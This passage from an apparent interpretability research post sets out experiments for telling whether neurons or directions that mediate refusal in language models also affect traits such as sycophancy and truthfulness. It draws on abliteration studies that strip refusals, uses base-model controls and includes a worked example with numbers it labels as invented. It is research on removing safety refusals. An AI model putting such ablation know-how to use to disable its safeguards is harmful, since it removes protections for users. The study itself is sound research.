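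The third test, equivalent to the fruit fly check, repeats the ablation in a model that never had safety training. A side effect that still appears there can't come from losing refusal. If it disappears, losing refusal might have caused it in the safety-trained model, or safety training might have given the component its second role.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ran a partial version of such a study in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They ablated a refusal direction in six versions of a small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, that differed in the kinds of safety material included in their original training. The version trained on every kind of safety material lost very few of its refusals, while some of the others lost many. But they measured only whether the models refused, so their results can't show whether any side effect depends on safety training.

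It is also hard to find a model that doesn't refuse. Even the SmolLM2 version trained on unfiltered text refused some requests. The forum post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. Recent training text probably contains many refusals by earlier chatbots. A model trained entirely on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as LLaMA 1, would be a cleaner control.

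The comparison also assumes that the ablation affects the same thing in both models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that chat and safety training change the refusal direction, and that a base model's direction has limited effect in the trained model. Nguyen and colleagues found that each of their three methods moved the direction away from the base model's. Researchers should therefore confirm that the component is active in the control model and repeat the test with a direction computed from that model.

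Base models are also poor controls because they differ from chat models in much more than refusal. It would be better to train two copies of one base model on the same ordinary instructions and add refusal examples for only one. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on such a mixture, with 16,000 harmless examples and 4,000 about safety. A copy trained on only the harmless examples would be close to a suitable control.

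### A worked example

Suppose researchers ablate a set of early neurons and compare the result with a control ablation that disrupts the model's processing of harmless text equally. The numbers in this example are invented, and all changes are in percentage points.

| | Refusal | Truthfulness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after the ablation | −90 | −7 | +12 |
| Change after the matched control | −1 | −5 | +1 |
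| Difference | −89 | −2 | +11 |

Most of the drop in truthfulness looks like general damage, though without the control it would have seemed a clear side effect. The remaining 2-point drop may be noise. If each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, as on TruthfulQA, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +2. Comparing the answers question by question could narrow the interval. Subtracting the control assumes that general damage adds to the specific effect, which may not be true when the damage is large.

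The sycophancy effect is real by this standard, and the selectivity is 89/11, or about 8. The researchers then restore the downstream refusal signal. Refusal returns almost to its original level, and the increase in sycophancy shrinks from 11 points to 2. So the refusal signal mediates 9 of the 11 points, and the other 2 are direct, although they could again be noise.

This result predicts the outcomes of the other tests. The mediated effect is a 9-point rise in sycophancy for an 89-point drop in refusal, or about 0.1 per point. A different method that lowers refusal by 60 points should therefore raise sycophancy by about 6, and one that lowers it by 30 should raise sycophancy by about 3. If the 60-point method leaves sycophancy unchanged, the restored signal probably carried something besides refusal. In a matched model without safety training, ablating the same neurons should raise sycophancy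 by no more than about 2 points.

Whether these neurons count as specific to refusal depends on why you want to know. Anyone who deletes them gets a model that is 12 points more sycophantic, whatever the cause. But for a researcher studying what the neurons do, only the 2 points of direct effect suggest a second role.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the results to expect if only one explanation is true and the assumptions of each test hold. More than one explanation may be true of a real component, including the neurons in the example.

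| Explanation | Ablation, compared with a matched control | Refusal removed in other ways | Downstream refusal signal restored | Same ablation without safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to refusal | Refusal falls and other traits stay the same | No side effect common to all methods | Refusal returns | No change in other traits |
| Directly pleiotropic | Refusal falls and other traits change | Side effect appears with only some methods | Refusal returns but the side effect remains | Side effect remains, if the component already has its second role |
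| Pleiotropic by mediation | Refusal falls and other traits change | Side effect appears with every method, in proportion to the refusal lost | Refusal returns and the side effect disappears | No side effect |
| Backed up by other components | Little change, but a large fall in refusal when the backups are removed too | Refusal falls if the method also disables the backups | Little to restore until the backups are removed | Little change, which says nothing about backups |
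| Damaged by the method | Changes no larger than the control's | Side effect follows general damage, not the refusal lost | Side effect remains | Similar damage |
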